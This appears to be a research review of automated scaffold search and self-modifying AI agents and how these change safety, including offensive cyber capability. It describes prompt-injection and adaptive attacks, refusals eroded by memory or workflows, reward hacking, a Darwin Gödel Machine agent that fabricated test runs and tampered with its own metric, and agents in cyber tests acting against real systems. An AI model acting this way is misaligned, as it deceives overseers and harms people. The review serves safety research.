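Rosser and Foerster suggest that adding safety to the score helped the search find more capable scaffolds. The best reading score was 79.0 in the safety mode and 72.3 in the capability mode. But the seeds also scored higher in the safety experiment, and the search improved on the best listed seed by one point in the safety mode and two in the capability mode. The safety mode gained more on the other two benchmarks, though all of these differences are within the margins of error.

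The capability gains were also much smaller than in Hu and colleagues' original experiments with GPT-3.5. Rosser and Foerster suggest that GPT-4o mini may have seen the test questions in training, that its higher starting scores make small improvements harder to tell from noise, and that its training had already taught it to reason in detail. Safety gains could shrink similarly, because a scaffold has less to fix in a model that already refuses most disguised requests. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found some sign of this in *EvoSafeHarness*. In their search for safer scaffolds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed only a light policy and two checks, while the less safe GLM-5 needed stricter controls.

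### From harmful answers to harmful actions

AgentBreeder's scaffolds arrange conversations between copies of a model and return an answer. They have no access to files, accounts or commands, so the safety score measures only whether the system writes harmful text. A scaffold could refuse every jailbreak in SaladData and still obey an instruction in a bug report to publish a site's passwords. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) argues that tests should cover the whole run, including tool use, because an agent can take risky actions before giving a harmless-looking answer.

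The tests also provide little evidence about skill, because SaladData measures compliance (c in the formula for expected harm) but not whether the help would work (s). A small model's harmful advice may be wrong, and a scaffold that made the advice more accurate could leave the harm score unchanged. Rosser and Foerster describe their work as a proof of concept with small populations and few benchmarks, and they leave tracing how agents use tools for future work.

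Several groups have since searched for safer scaffolds for agents that do use tools, while guarding against the refusals that AgentBreeder rewarded. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o mini, on tasks where an attacker hides instructions in the emails or web pages that the agent reads. In its search, a scaffold can't become a parent unless it preserves usefulness. The selected scaffold cut the success rate of attacks from 50.4% to 3.0%, and the share of tasks the agent completed under attack rose slightly, from 36.1% to 39.1%. An existing defense, CaMeL, stopped every attack in the same tests, but the agent using it completed none of the 60 ordinary tasks.

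The result was weaker on a second benchmark, which covers a broader range of unsafe behavior and was run with a different small model. Unsafe outcomes fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, but helpfulness also fell, from 54.8% to 48.3%.

Li and colleagues scored scaffolds separately on usefulness, resistance to direct harmful requests and resistance to hidden instructions, because a search that counted only attacks would reward a scaffold for refusing everything. A critic that never saw the search tasks rejected rules that depended on particular file names or phrases. Across 15 combinations of model and type of work, the success rate of direct harmful requests on held-out tasks fell from 50.9% to 12.6%. Usefulness fell by 3.3 points. This is considerably better evidence than AgentBreeder's that a search can make an agent safer without making it useless.

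The search's share of such a gain depends on the starting scaffold, as it does for capability. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) began with a scaffold that people had already designed for safety. On the benchmark used for the search, that scaffold had reduced successful attacks from 34.6% to 8.6%, and the search reduced them to 5.5%. The search's smaller contribution still carried over to new tasks. On AgentHarm, a separate set of harmful requests, it roughly halved the harm score, from 19.8% to 9.8%.

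A safer score against a fixed set of attacks can still give a false sense of security, since real attackers adapt. Wang and colleagues therefore kept some of their safest scaffolds fixed and searched for new attacks on them, counting an attack only if the agent also finished the user's task. They found 82 such attacks, 43 of which succeeded against all four of the other scaffolds they tried. This suggests a latent weakness in GPT-4o mini, although the scaffolds may also share flaws if they descend from the same starting code. When they added the new attacks to the scaffold search, it found more scaffolds with very low attack rates than a search of the same length without them.

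## How measured safety moves when scaffolds change or rewrite themselves

Developers usually change a scaffold to make an agent more useful, and any change in safety is a side effect. In experiments, safety has fallen, risen or stayed the same. The most carefully controlled experiment compares scaffolds that people wrote beforehand and did not change during the test. Safety fell most in agents that revise their own workflow or memory.

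### The same questions in four configurations

Gringras put 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks to six leading models of early 2026. Each model answered every question in four configurations, producing 62,808 responses. Gringras then removed faulty records, including 2,000 answers from the wrong Gemini model, which left 60,112 responses. Gringras had preregistered the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

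Three of the benchmarks are multiple choice. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a third tests for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. The fourth combines two sets of requests, XSTest and OR-Bench, and rewards a model for refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that sound dangerous.

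One configuration called the model directly. Another ran a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model checked the first copy's answer for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the first copy could then revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls answered them, and a final call combined the results.

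| | Safe responses | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | – | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within two points as negligible. The differences for ReAct and the critic fell within that margin, but map-reduce exceeded it, producing about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions.

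Much of the map-reduce loss occurred because the scaffold rarely passed a multiple-choice question's answer options to the calls that answered its sub-questions. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, about half of the original questions had options, but only eight of the 423 sub-question prompts included any. The final call received the whole question and had to match the earlier calls' open-ended answers to the options.

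To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every prompt and reran 200 questions with five of the models. The models gave 854 safe answers out of 1,000 with a direct call, 681 with map-reduce, and 784 with map-reduce and the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 60% of the loss. The share recovered ranged from 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 to none for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, which may have contributed to the recovery.

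Ordinary questions don't include a list of options that map-reduce could drop, so the 7.3 points probably overstate the harm it would do in real use. But a scaffold that splits up a task can also drop other things, such as a warning or the reason for a request.

The answer format affected scores about as much as the worst scaffold did. Gringras gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and open-ended scores were higher by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. The two forms need different graders, which could account for part of each gap. The BBQ gap was 16.2 points in the first version of the study, according to Gringras's post about it, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*.

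### What an average near zero hides

In the revised results, the scaffold accounts for only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes (0.4% in the first version), while the choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1%. Scaffolds could still matter for safety despite this small share. Each response counts as either safe or unsafe, so most of the variation is between individual responses, and no set of averages between 69% and 76% could explain much of it. The four averages in the table work out to a share of about 0.4%, even though one of them is 7.3 points below the direct call. The share also leaves out any effect that helps one model and hurts another.

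Gringras found an example of these opposite effects on the sycophancy questions. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion. It omits Gemini, whose answers to these questions were faulty.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
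| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

An agent built on Opus would go from resisting the user's opinion about half the time to about a third of the time, but a developer who read only the last row would expect no change.

Each sycophancy question includes a description of the user, and a possible explanation is that the model sometimes copied the user's politics, values or opinions into its sub-questions. Opus did this for half of the questions, and resisted the user's opinion on 18.7% of them, compared with 46.0% when it left those details out. Llama 4 copied them for only a quarter of the questions. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the questions where a model copies such details may be harder to begin with, so the explanation needs a new test.

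The critic's average effect of −0.8 points combines opposite effects on different benchmarks. It raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points but cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the wording of the review. Strict instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by between 2.3 and 22.0 points, and the models more often replied that the passage didn't contain the answer when it did. Strict instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six. A few sentences in a prompt therefore mattered more than the number of calls, and some of the safety loss measured on BBQ is excessive caution.

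A rising score can also hide a loss in safety. Map-reduce improved the combined XSTest and OR-Bench score by 8.4 points. Part of the gain came from GPT-5.2, which refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%. But Llama 4's refusal rate for dangerous requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%, and most people would care more about that drop.

The study's benchmarks grade answers, not actions, and its scaffolds are simple. Gringras also built the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, although map-reduce still lost 5.6 points with Opus excluded. The most important limit for scaffold search is that nobody had selected these scaffolds for high scores. A search could select a scaffold whose effect on safety is far from the average.

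### Workflows, memories and tools that change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harmful side effects in agents that improve themselves. Some agents retrained their own models and generally became less safe, but that result concerns weights, not scaffolds. The others kept their weights fixed and changed their workflow, memory or tools.

The workflow experiment is the closest to scaffold search. AFlow, a search program, spent 20 rounds improving a scaffold for HumanEval's short programming problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the backbone model. It started from a scaffold that called the model once and returned its answer. Shao and colleagues then tested the starting scaffold and the best one AFlow found on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code. In the memory experiment, an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times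 and wrote down strategies that had helped. It then received the same harmful requests with those notes in its prompt.

| | Before | After | After, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

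The percentages are consistent with a set of 160 requests, in which case the workflow agent's refusals fell from 58 to 9 and the memory agent's from 159 to 87.

The improved workflow, which looks harmless, asks the model for three independent solutions and has another call choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that this call tended to prefer the more detailed solution, so a refusal, which contains no solution, is rarely chosen. If each attempt had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the measured 5.6%. The match is partly luck, because real attempts at the same request aren't independent, but it suggests that asking the original agent three times and keeping the most detailed answer would have given a similar result. The search seems to have amplified an existing weakness, since the model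 already complied with most of the requests.

The memory result is more worrying, because the model had refused nearly everything. Its notes from fixing ordinary bugs were enough to end almost half of those refusals. If every request that the agent didn't refuse counts as compliance, then compliance (c in the formula for expected harm) rose from 0.6% to 45.6%. Actual harm rose by less, because fewer than half of those attempts succeeded.

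Reminders to consider safety, or to treat the notes as references rather than rules, recovered only part of the loss. Each experiment tested one model on one set of harmful requests. The workflow result concerns one selected scaffold, and another search might have found a scaffold with a different effect.

Shao and colleagues also tested how an agent's record of past successes can mislead it. They wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which some shortcut had earned good ratings. With these histories in memory, most of the leading models they tested took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, against the interests of the customer or the business, while none did without the histories. This is reward hacking, though the researchers had planted the evidence that the shortcut earned good ratings. In a longer simulation, a customer service agent built up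 its own history and behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began giving refunds too freely, a change that a safety test in round 50 would have missed.

The tool results are harder to interpret. Eight models each faced 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could write a tool in the first task and reuse it in the second, where a security flaw would matter. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. But there is no baseline from before the agents wrote their tools, and an agent that wrote fresh code each time might have made the same mistakes. The result shows that the agents write insecure code, but not that reusing their own tools makes them less safe.

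In a related test, the researchers hid malicious code in software from the internet, and the agents had to decide whether to adopt the software. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised this to 69.0%. Only the prompt changed, so much of the original failure was due to the scaffold's instructions.

### Experience from harmless tasks

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary experience regularly makes agents less safe, using seven models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and four sizes of Qwen3. The models' weights stayed fixed. Each agent first collected notes from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. It then received harmful tasks in the same kind of setting, and at each step the scaffold added the three most relevant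 notes to the prompt.

Attack success here means the share of harmful tasks the agent carried out. The averages below come from the published figures for the seven models.

| Harmful tasks | Attack success before | Attack success after | Increase for individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART, in a web browser | 47.1% | 59.0% | 6 to 14 points |
| Agent-SafetyBench, web tasks | 48.8% | 52.2% | 1.8 to 6.7 points |
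| SafeAgentBench, in a household | 22.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 to 11.9 points |

Attack success rose in all 21 comparisons. Some of the increases are small enough that each could be due to chance, and the comparisons aren't independent because the models faced the same tasks. Even so, such a consistent rise across models and benchmarks would be surprising if experience had no overall effect.

Long prompts can make models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether the notes did harm simply by making the prompt longer. They replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. For the five models in this comparison, average attack success on BrowserART was 41.2% without notes, 53.4% with notes and 42.6% with the extra instructions. Most of the increase therefore came from the content of the notes. The agent they tested became even less safe when it retrieved more notes at a time.

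The researchers then read the cases in which an agent had become unsafe. Most of the notes described how to carry out a task, such as opening a container and placing an object in it, and very few described when to stop, because a collection of completed tasks contains few examples of declining one. With such notes in the prompt, the agents more often went ahead instead of declining.

Part of the increase came from skill, however. In some cases the agent hadn't refused the harmful task before, but had failed because it wrote its commands in the wrong format, which the notes fixed. This explains between 18% and 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, and up to 17% of the browser cases. Knowing how to place an object also helps with harmless tasks. These cases raise the chance of success (s), not the willingness to comply, so the change in willingness is smaller than the change in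 attack success.

Deployed agents will receive some harmful requests, and their notes on those could include refusals. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and controlled what the notes recorded. With GPT-4o, notes on completed harmful tasks raised attack success further, while notes on refusals kept it lower. But the agent with refusals in its memory also completed fewer harmless tasks, much like the scaffolds in AgentBreeder that refused anything outside their subject.

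These agents didn't search in the full sense, because no program compared rival scaffolds and kept the best. But memory is part of the scaffold, and a search that rewards finished tasks could easily favor a memory full of finished tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the experiments so far, a separate program or fixed procedure changed the scaffold. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agent changes its own scaffold, and the system shows both a large gain and a safety problem. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible for most practical changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a test on coding tasks instead.

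The process starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent takes a short test of ten tasks, and if it can still edit code, it joins the archive and takes a longer test. As in Meta Agent Search, weak agents stay in the archive. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored below their parents.

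Fixing bugs and improving a coding agent are both programming tasks, so in principle an agent that gets better at one gets better at the other. Zhang and colleagues tested this by also running the search with the original agent making every change. That version improved at first but soon leveled off and finished behind the full system. Few of the experiments on compounding gains let the improver itself improve, and this result is evidence that doing so helps, though it doesn't show that progress speeds up. One run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so it is slow to check how much results vary by chance.

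After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% with o3-mini. The Polyglot gain was larger on the 50 tasks that guided the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%, so some of that gain came from lucky selection or a fit to those tasks. The SWE-bench figure comes from tasks that the search used, and Zhang and colleagues give no score for the full benchmark.

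The agents had learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, to make several attempts and choose the best, and to take earlier attempts into account. The starting agent was deliberately built without these abilities. As with Self-Harness, much of the gain therefore comes from ordinary good practice, and some comes from extra computation.

The improvements carried over to other models. Zhang and colleagues ran the starting agent and the best SWE-bench agent with two models not used in that search.

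| Model | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was weaker: the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%. This is better transfer than most of the later searches achieved, perhaps because the search started from a bare agent, which left many generally useful features to add.

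*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of a project it helped run, reports that an agent sometimes claimed to have run tests that it had never run. The false record stayed in its prompt, and the agent later treated it as proof that its code worked. The researchers wrote a measure of this fault and asked the system to improve its score. Many of the resulting changes addressed the fault. Others interfered with the measure, against explicit instructions, and one of these earned a perfect score without solving the problem.

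The cheating happened in this side experiment, and nothing suggests that it produced the gains on SWE-bench or Polyglot. It is still a clear case of reward hacking by a system that can edit its own code. The system used that same ability to build a better file editor and to tamper with the evidence about its own behavior.

The researchers caught the tampering because the archive keeps every change and its origin. They also ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and little access to the web. Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents' performance, reviewed the changes to their code, and report no harmful or malicious behavior. That is reassuring about sabotage, but reviewing code changes wouldn't necessarily reveal that an agent had become more willing to accept harmful requests, as Shao and colleagues' workflow had, even though it looked harmless.

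The agents also couldn't change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Such limits may be harder to keep in later systems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. An agent like that can differ from the version its developers tested.

### Whether searching for capability alone lowers safety

A result from *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points the other way. MemoHarness is a search that stores a diagnosis of each success and failure and uses these records to adapt the scaffold to every new task. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the backbone model, the scaffold it developed on Terminal-Bench raised the score on 18 held-out terminal tasks from 72.2% to 80.6%. The same scaffold raised the score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse, from 0.879 to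 0.909. Scaffolds developed on programming problems and on financial analysis also reached 0.909.

The search never scored safety, so these scaffolds are a fair test of how searching for capability affects it. But the safety gain is tiny, and Huang and colleagues report no margin of error. The scores are consistent with the agent handling 30 of 33 requests correctly instead of 29. The result is good evidence against a collapse in refusals like the one Shao and colleagues found, but very weak evidence of an improvement. It also shows that reusing experience needn't make a model noticeably more compliant, at least when the requests call for an answer rather than actions with tools.

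AgentBreeder's capability-only runs showed no loss of safety either, and the coding searches by Yu and colleagues suggested at most a small one. Together, the experiments don't show that searching for capability has a consistent effect on safety. The large losses come from one workflow search and from agents that collect memories, and the researchers in those studies were looking for failures.

There is still reason to expect more losses than gains in safety. A search for capability uses harmless tasks, where refusing or pausing to ask permission almost never earns a point. An edit that makes the agent less likely to stop can therefore raise its score, while an edit that makes it more cautious can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. This selection pressure against caution is weak if the agent rarely refuses the search tasks, and the effect on safety is then mostly chance. The pressure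 should be stronger for agents that often stop to ask.

A scaffold's details probably matter more than whether a search produced it. Choosing the fullest of several answers removes refusals almost automatically, and notes on completed jobs encourage the model to complete the next one. A tool that lists a folder's files has no obvious effect of this kind. Developers could check any new scaffold for the first two features, but the design alone may not be enough to predict the effect. In Gringras's results on sycophancy, the same scaffold moved two models in opposite directions.

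This evidence comes from only a few searches. Shao and colleagues report one workflow search, Huang and colleagues three, and Rosser and Foerster three that ignored safety. A better experiment would repeat a capability search many times from the same starting scaffold, with several models, and test every final scaffold on the same harmful tasks and their harmless twins. That would show the average effect on safety and how often a search produces a scaffold as compliant as the one AFlow found.

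## Scaffolds and dangerous skills: the case of cybersecurity

An agent that gets better at finding flaws in software becomes more useful both to the people who maintain that software and to anyone who wants to break into it, even if the agent is no more willing to accept harmful requests than before. Automatic improvement also arguably works unusually well on this kind of task, in which case scaffold search could add more to attacks than to most ordinary work.

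### Why search might favor attackers

In their study of offensive agents, Wei and colleagues argue that an intruder usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, because the agent has either gained access to something it shouldn't have or failed to. A search can therefore score attacks with little effort and without a human judge, which it couldn't do for business plans. Successful attacks also pay well enough that an attacker can afford many failures. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone brings in more than a billion dollars a year.

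They add that some targets allow unlimited practice. An attacker who has a copy of a program can attack it, fail, restore it and try again. On other targets, failed attempts have lasting effects. A login page may lock an account after several failures, so an agent may get only one real chance and has to make any improvements beforehand.

Each premise is partly true, but the first applies to ordinary programming as well as to attacks, because both have reliable checks. Terminal-Bench has such checks, yet the scaffolds that Wang and colleagues evolved on it did no better on new tasks than the starting scaffold. A reliable check helps repeated attempts at least as much as it helps scaffold search, because the agent can keep trying until one attempt passes. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to worry about repeated attempts than about scaffold search.

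The check also doesn't measure everything an attacker wants. Most intruders want to stay unnoticed, and they may not learn until much later that they set off an alarm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that the simulated networks it used in early 2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts. A search that used such a network could easily select a scaffold that triggers alerts and that a watchful company would catch. Cheating can also make the scores wrong. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a search would tend to keep any scaffold that encouraged it.

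The money gives people a reason to pay for a search, but it doesn't show whether the search would find anything. Defenders can also earn money from the same skill through bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws.

Wei and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can't reset the real target could gather information about it and practice on an imitation. A scaffold tuned to the imitation may fail where the real system differs, which is the usual problem with held-out tasks. The system's owner can avoid this problem by practicing on an exact copy.

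This kind of practice is also risky. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. A scaffold search increases the risk by multiplying the number of runs. If one run in 1,000 escaped its test environment, a search that tried 60 scaffolds on 40 tasks each would have about a 91% chance of at least one escape.

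### One open model and eight GPU-hours

Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could gain with very little money and no outside help. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024 that is now long out of date, in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag contests, where the agent must find a hidden piece of text and a program checks the answer. The main test used 36 problems from a high school competition, and another 54 were reserved for retraining and search. The budget was eight hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, which cost less than $36.

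They tried five ways of improving the agent.

| Method | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The number of independent tries | Large gains that shrink with each further try |
| Longer attempts | The limit on steps per try | Gains up to 40 steps and none beyond |
| Prompt rewriting | The opening prompt, after each failure at a task | The largest gain |
| Retraining | The weights, using 33 successful runs | Higher scores on the held-out problems |
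| Workflow revision | The scaffold, before the attack | Higher scores, but erratic progress |

The starting agent solved 58% of the test problems with one attempt of up to 20 steps. The best result was more than 40% higher in relative terms, or at least 81%.

That figure compares the starting agent's pass@1 with the improved agent's pass@k. If the agent had a 58% chance of solving each problem, a second attempt would raise the score to 82%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so reaching 82% would take more than two attempts, but the budget allowed up to 33. Repeated attempts could therefore produce the headline gain without a much better agent.

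Wei and colleagues describe the benefit of repeated attempts with a formula from earlier work, given here without a stray minus sign in their version:

R = exp(a × k^b)

R is the share of problems solved within k attempts, and a and b are negative numbers that depend on the agent and the problems. Suppose a is −0.545, so that one attempt solves 58% of the problems, and b is −0.5. Four attempts would then solve 76%, and 16 would solve 87%. The first three extra attempts add 18 percentage points, while the next 12 add only 11.

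Prompt rewriting did better than plain repetition, although the budget covered at most 15 rounds of it. After each failure, the same model read the record of the attempt and wrote advice for the next one, including what to stop doing. The advice applies to only one problem, so the agent has to start again on the next. This makes prompt rewriting closer to the sequential refinement that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline than to a search for a reusable scaffold.

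Of the five, only workflow revision is a real scaffold search. It followed Hu and colleagues' method, with Qwen as its own meta agent, and found workflows that beat the original. Wei and colleagues plot the size of this gain but don't state it in their results. They also report large swings between rounds, which they attribute to how little the meta agent learns from a score alone. Each round took about two GPU-hours, so the budget covered only three rounds, compared with 25 or 30 in Hu and colleagues' searches.

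Retraining also used most of the compute budget, taking 7.1 GPU-hours. Training for longer made the agent's attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of making several. After either retraining or workflow revision, an attacker had enough compute left for at most three attempts per problem.

For an attacker who can retry freely, most of the gain came from retrying, with or without better advice. An attacker who gets only one chance at a target can use neither repetition nor prompt rewriting, and has to rely on longer attempts, retraining or a better workflow. Scaffold search therefore matters most for targets that are hardest to practice on.

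The study probably understates what a search could now add. Its meta agent was weak and, unlike the one in Meta-Harness, was given only scores. Real attackers can also use outside help, which the study ruled out. But 36 high school problems are a small and easy sample, and the published margins of error cover differences between attempts, not the choice of problems. Wei and colleagues didn't run the five methods on ordinary work, so the experiment can't show that search helps attackers more than other users.

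### What a new model adds

The clearest recent jump in offensive skill came from new models. In December 2026, the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The institute had spent five months building the network and, its chief executive wrote, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer."

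Earlier test networks contained a deliberate weak path for the agent to find, but Zero Energy had none. The agents' only guidance was the goal of taking administrative control of the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. It was small, had no real users, and lacked the cloud services that most organizations rely on. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A configuration error also let the agents reach protected services without first breaking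 into the outer machines.

These conditions limit what the result implies for a well-defended company, but they matter less to the comparison between models. Something in the newer models let them succeed every time where earlier models had always failed. The newer of the two had a median cost per success of $168, against $429 for the other, and a median time of 15.4 hours against 42.6. A better model can thus save the time and money that people often try to save with a scaffold.

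Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found large gains across several sets of tasks and reports these success rates in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack and recover from setbacks.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
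| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Success at least doubled at every level where either model had any success. Wei and colleagues' gain of just over 40% was smaller, but they started from a much higher score on much easier problems, so the two figures don't measure the relative strength of models and scaffolds.

The same pattern appeared earlier on the institute's 32-step network, The Last Ones. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in three of ten attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps. The institute also tracks the time horizon of leading models on security tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. In February 2026, it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's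 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

None of this required developers to aim at hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks that offensive skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. The same probably applies to scaffolds, so a search could make an agent a better attacker even if it included no security tasks.

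Attackers can't always use the best models, especially with safeguards off. But AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Someone who depends on open models can therefore often wait half a year instead of running a scaffold search. The finding predates the Astra models, which open models may take longer to match.

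### Why the credit is hard to divide

The amount of computation an agent may use complicates all these comparisons. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI found that raising the token limit changed the measured capability of agents, the difficulty of tasks they could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to advance. The trend of doubling every 4.7 months is based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many, so a test capped at 2.5 million would have missed this ability.

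A larger budget doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because the model always works inside a scaffold. Wei and colleagues saw no benefit beyond 40 steps. Their agent often got stuck repeating a command, and long histories could fill the space available for the model's input, especially if the scaffold had no way of shortening them. A stronger model or a simple rule in the scaffold might have stopped the repetition, and either change would have made the extra budget useful.

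The institute thinks better scaffolding, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve on the Zero Energy results. GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeded every time, so improvement would mean succeeding faster, more cheaply or under harder conditions. It would be more informative to give GPT-5.6 Sol a scaffold found by a long search and see whether it ever succeeds.

Some tools for such experiments exist, including Stormbreaker, which the US Department of Energy describes. It lets a tester vary the prompts, tools or environment in a controlled experiment and measure the effect. Running old and new models in both plain and searched scaffolds would produce the same kind of grid researchers have used for ordinary programming.

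### Attack frameworks in real use

Attackers already build scaffolds. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a case that Anthropic reported in November 2025 as the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. The consultancy argues that cyber risk increasingly comes from the whole system, including the model, the harness, the tools and the freedom to act, and that testing models in isolation understates the danger. It sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming readers, but a model does need some way to send commands to a network before it can break into one. The campaign shows that such a system can work in practice, but not how much the scaffold contributed, because nobody ran the same campaign with the same model in a plainer scaffold.

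Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. In many of them, attackers combined agent frameworks that security testers had designed for authorized tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks had changed in speed, scale, persistence and cost.

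In the expected-harm formula, these frameworks seem mainly to raise the number of attempts, an effect that a benchmark measuring only the success rate would miss. An adequate scaffold that many people can run may do more damage than a better one that few people have. The agency's account also suggests that cheap, capable models were just as necessary as the frameworks.

### The same skills in defense

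Defenders can use the same scaffolds to find flaws before attackers do. In July 2026, AISI described an exercise in which its engineers used leading models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that AI allows people to find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever". Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month.

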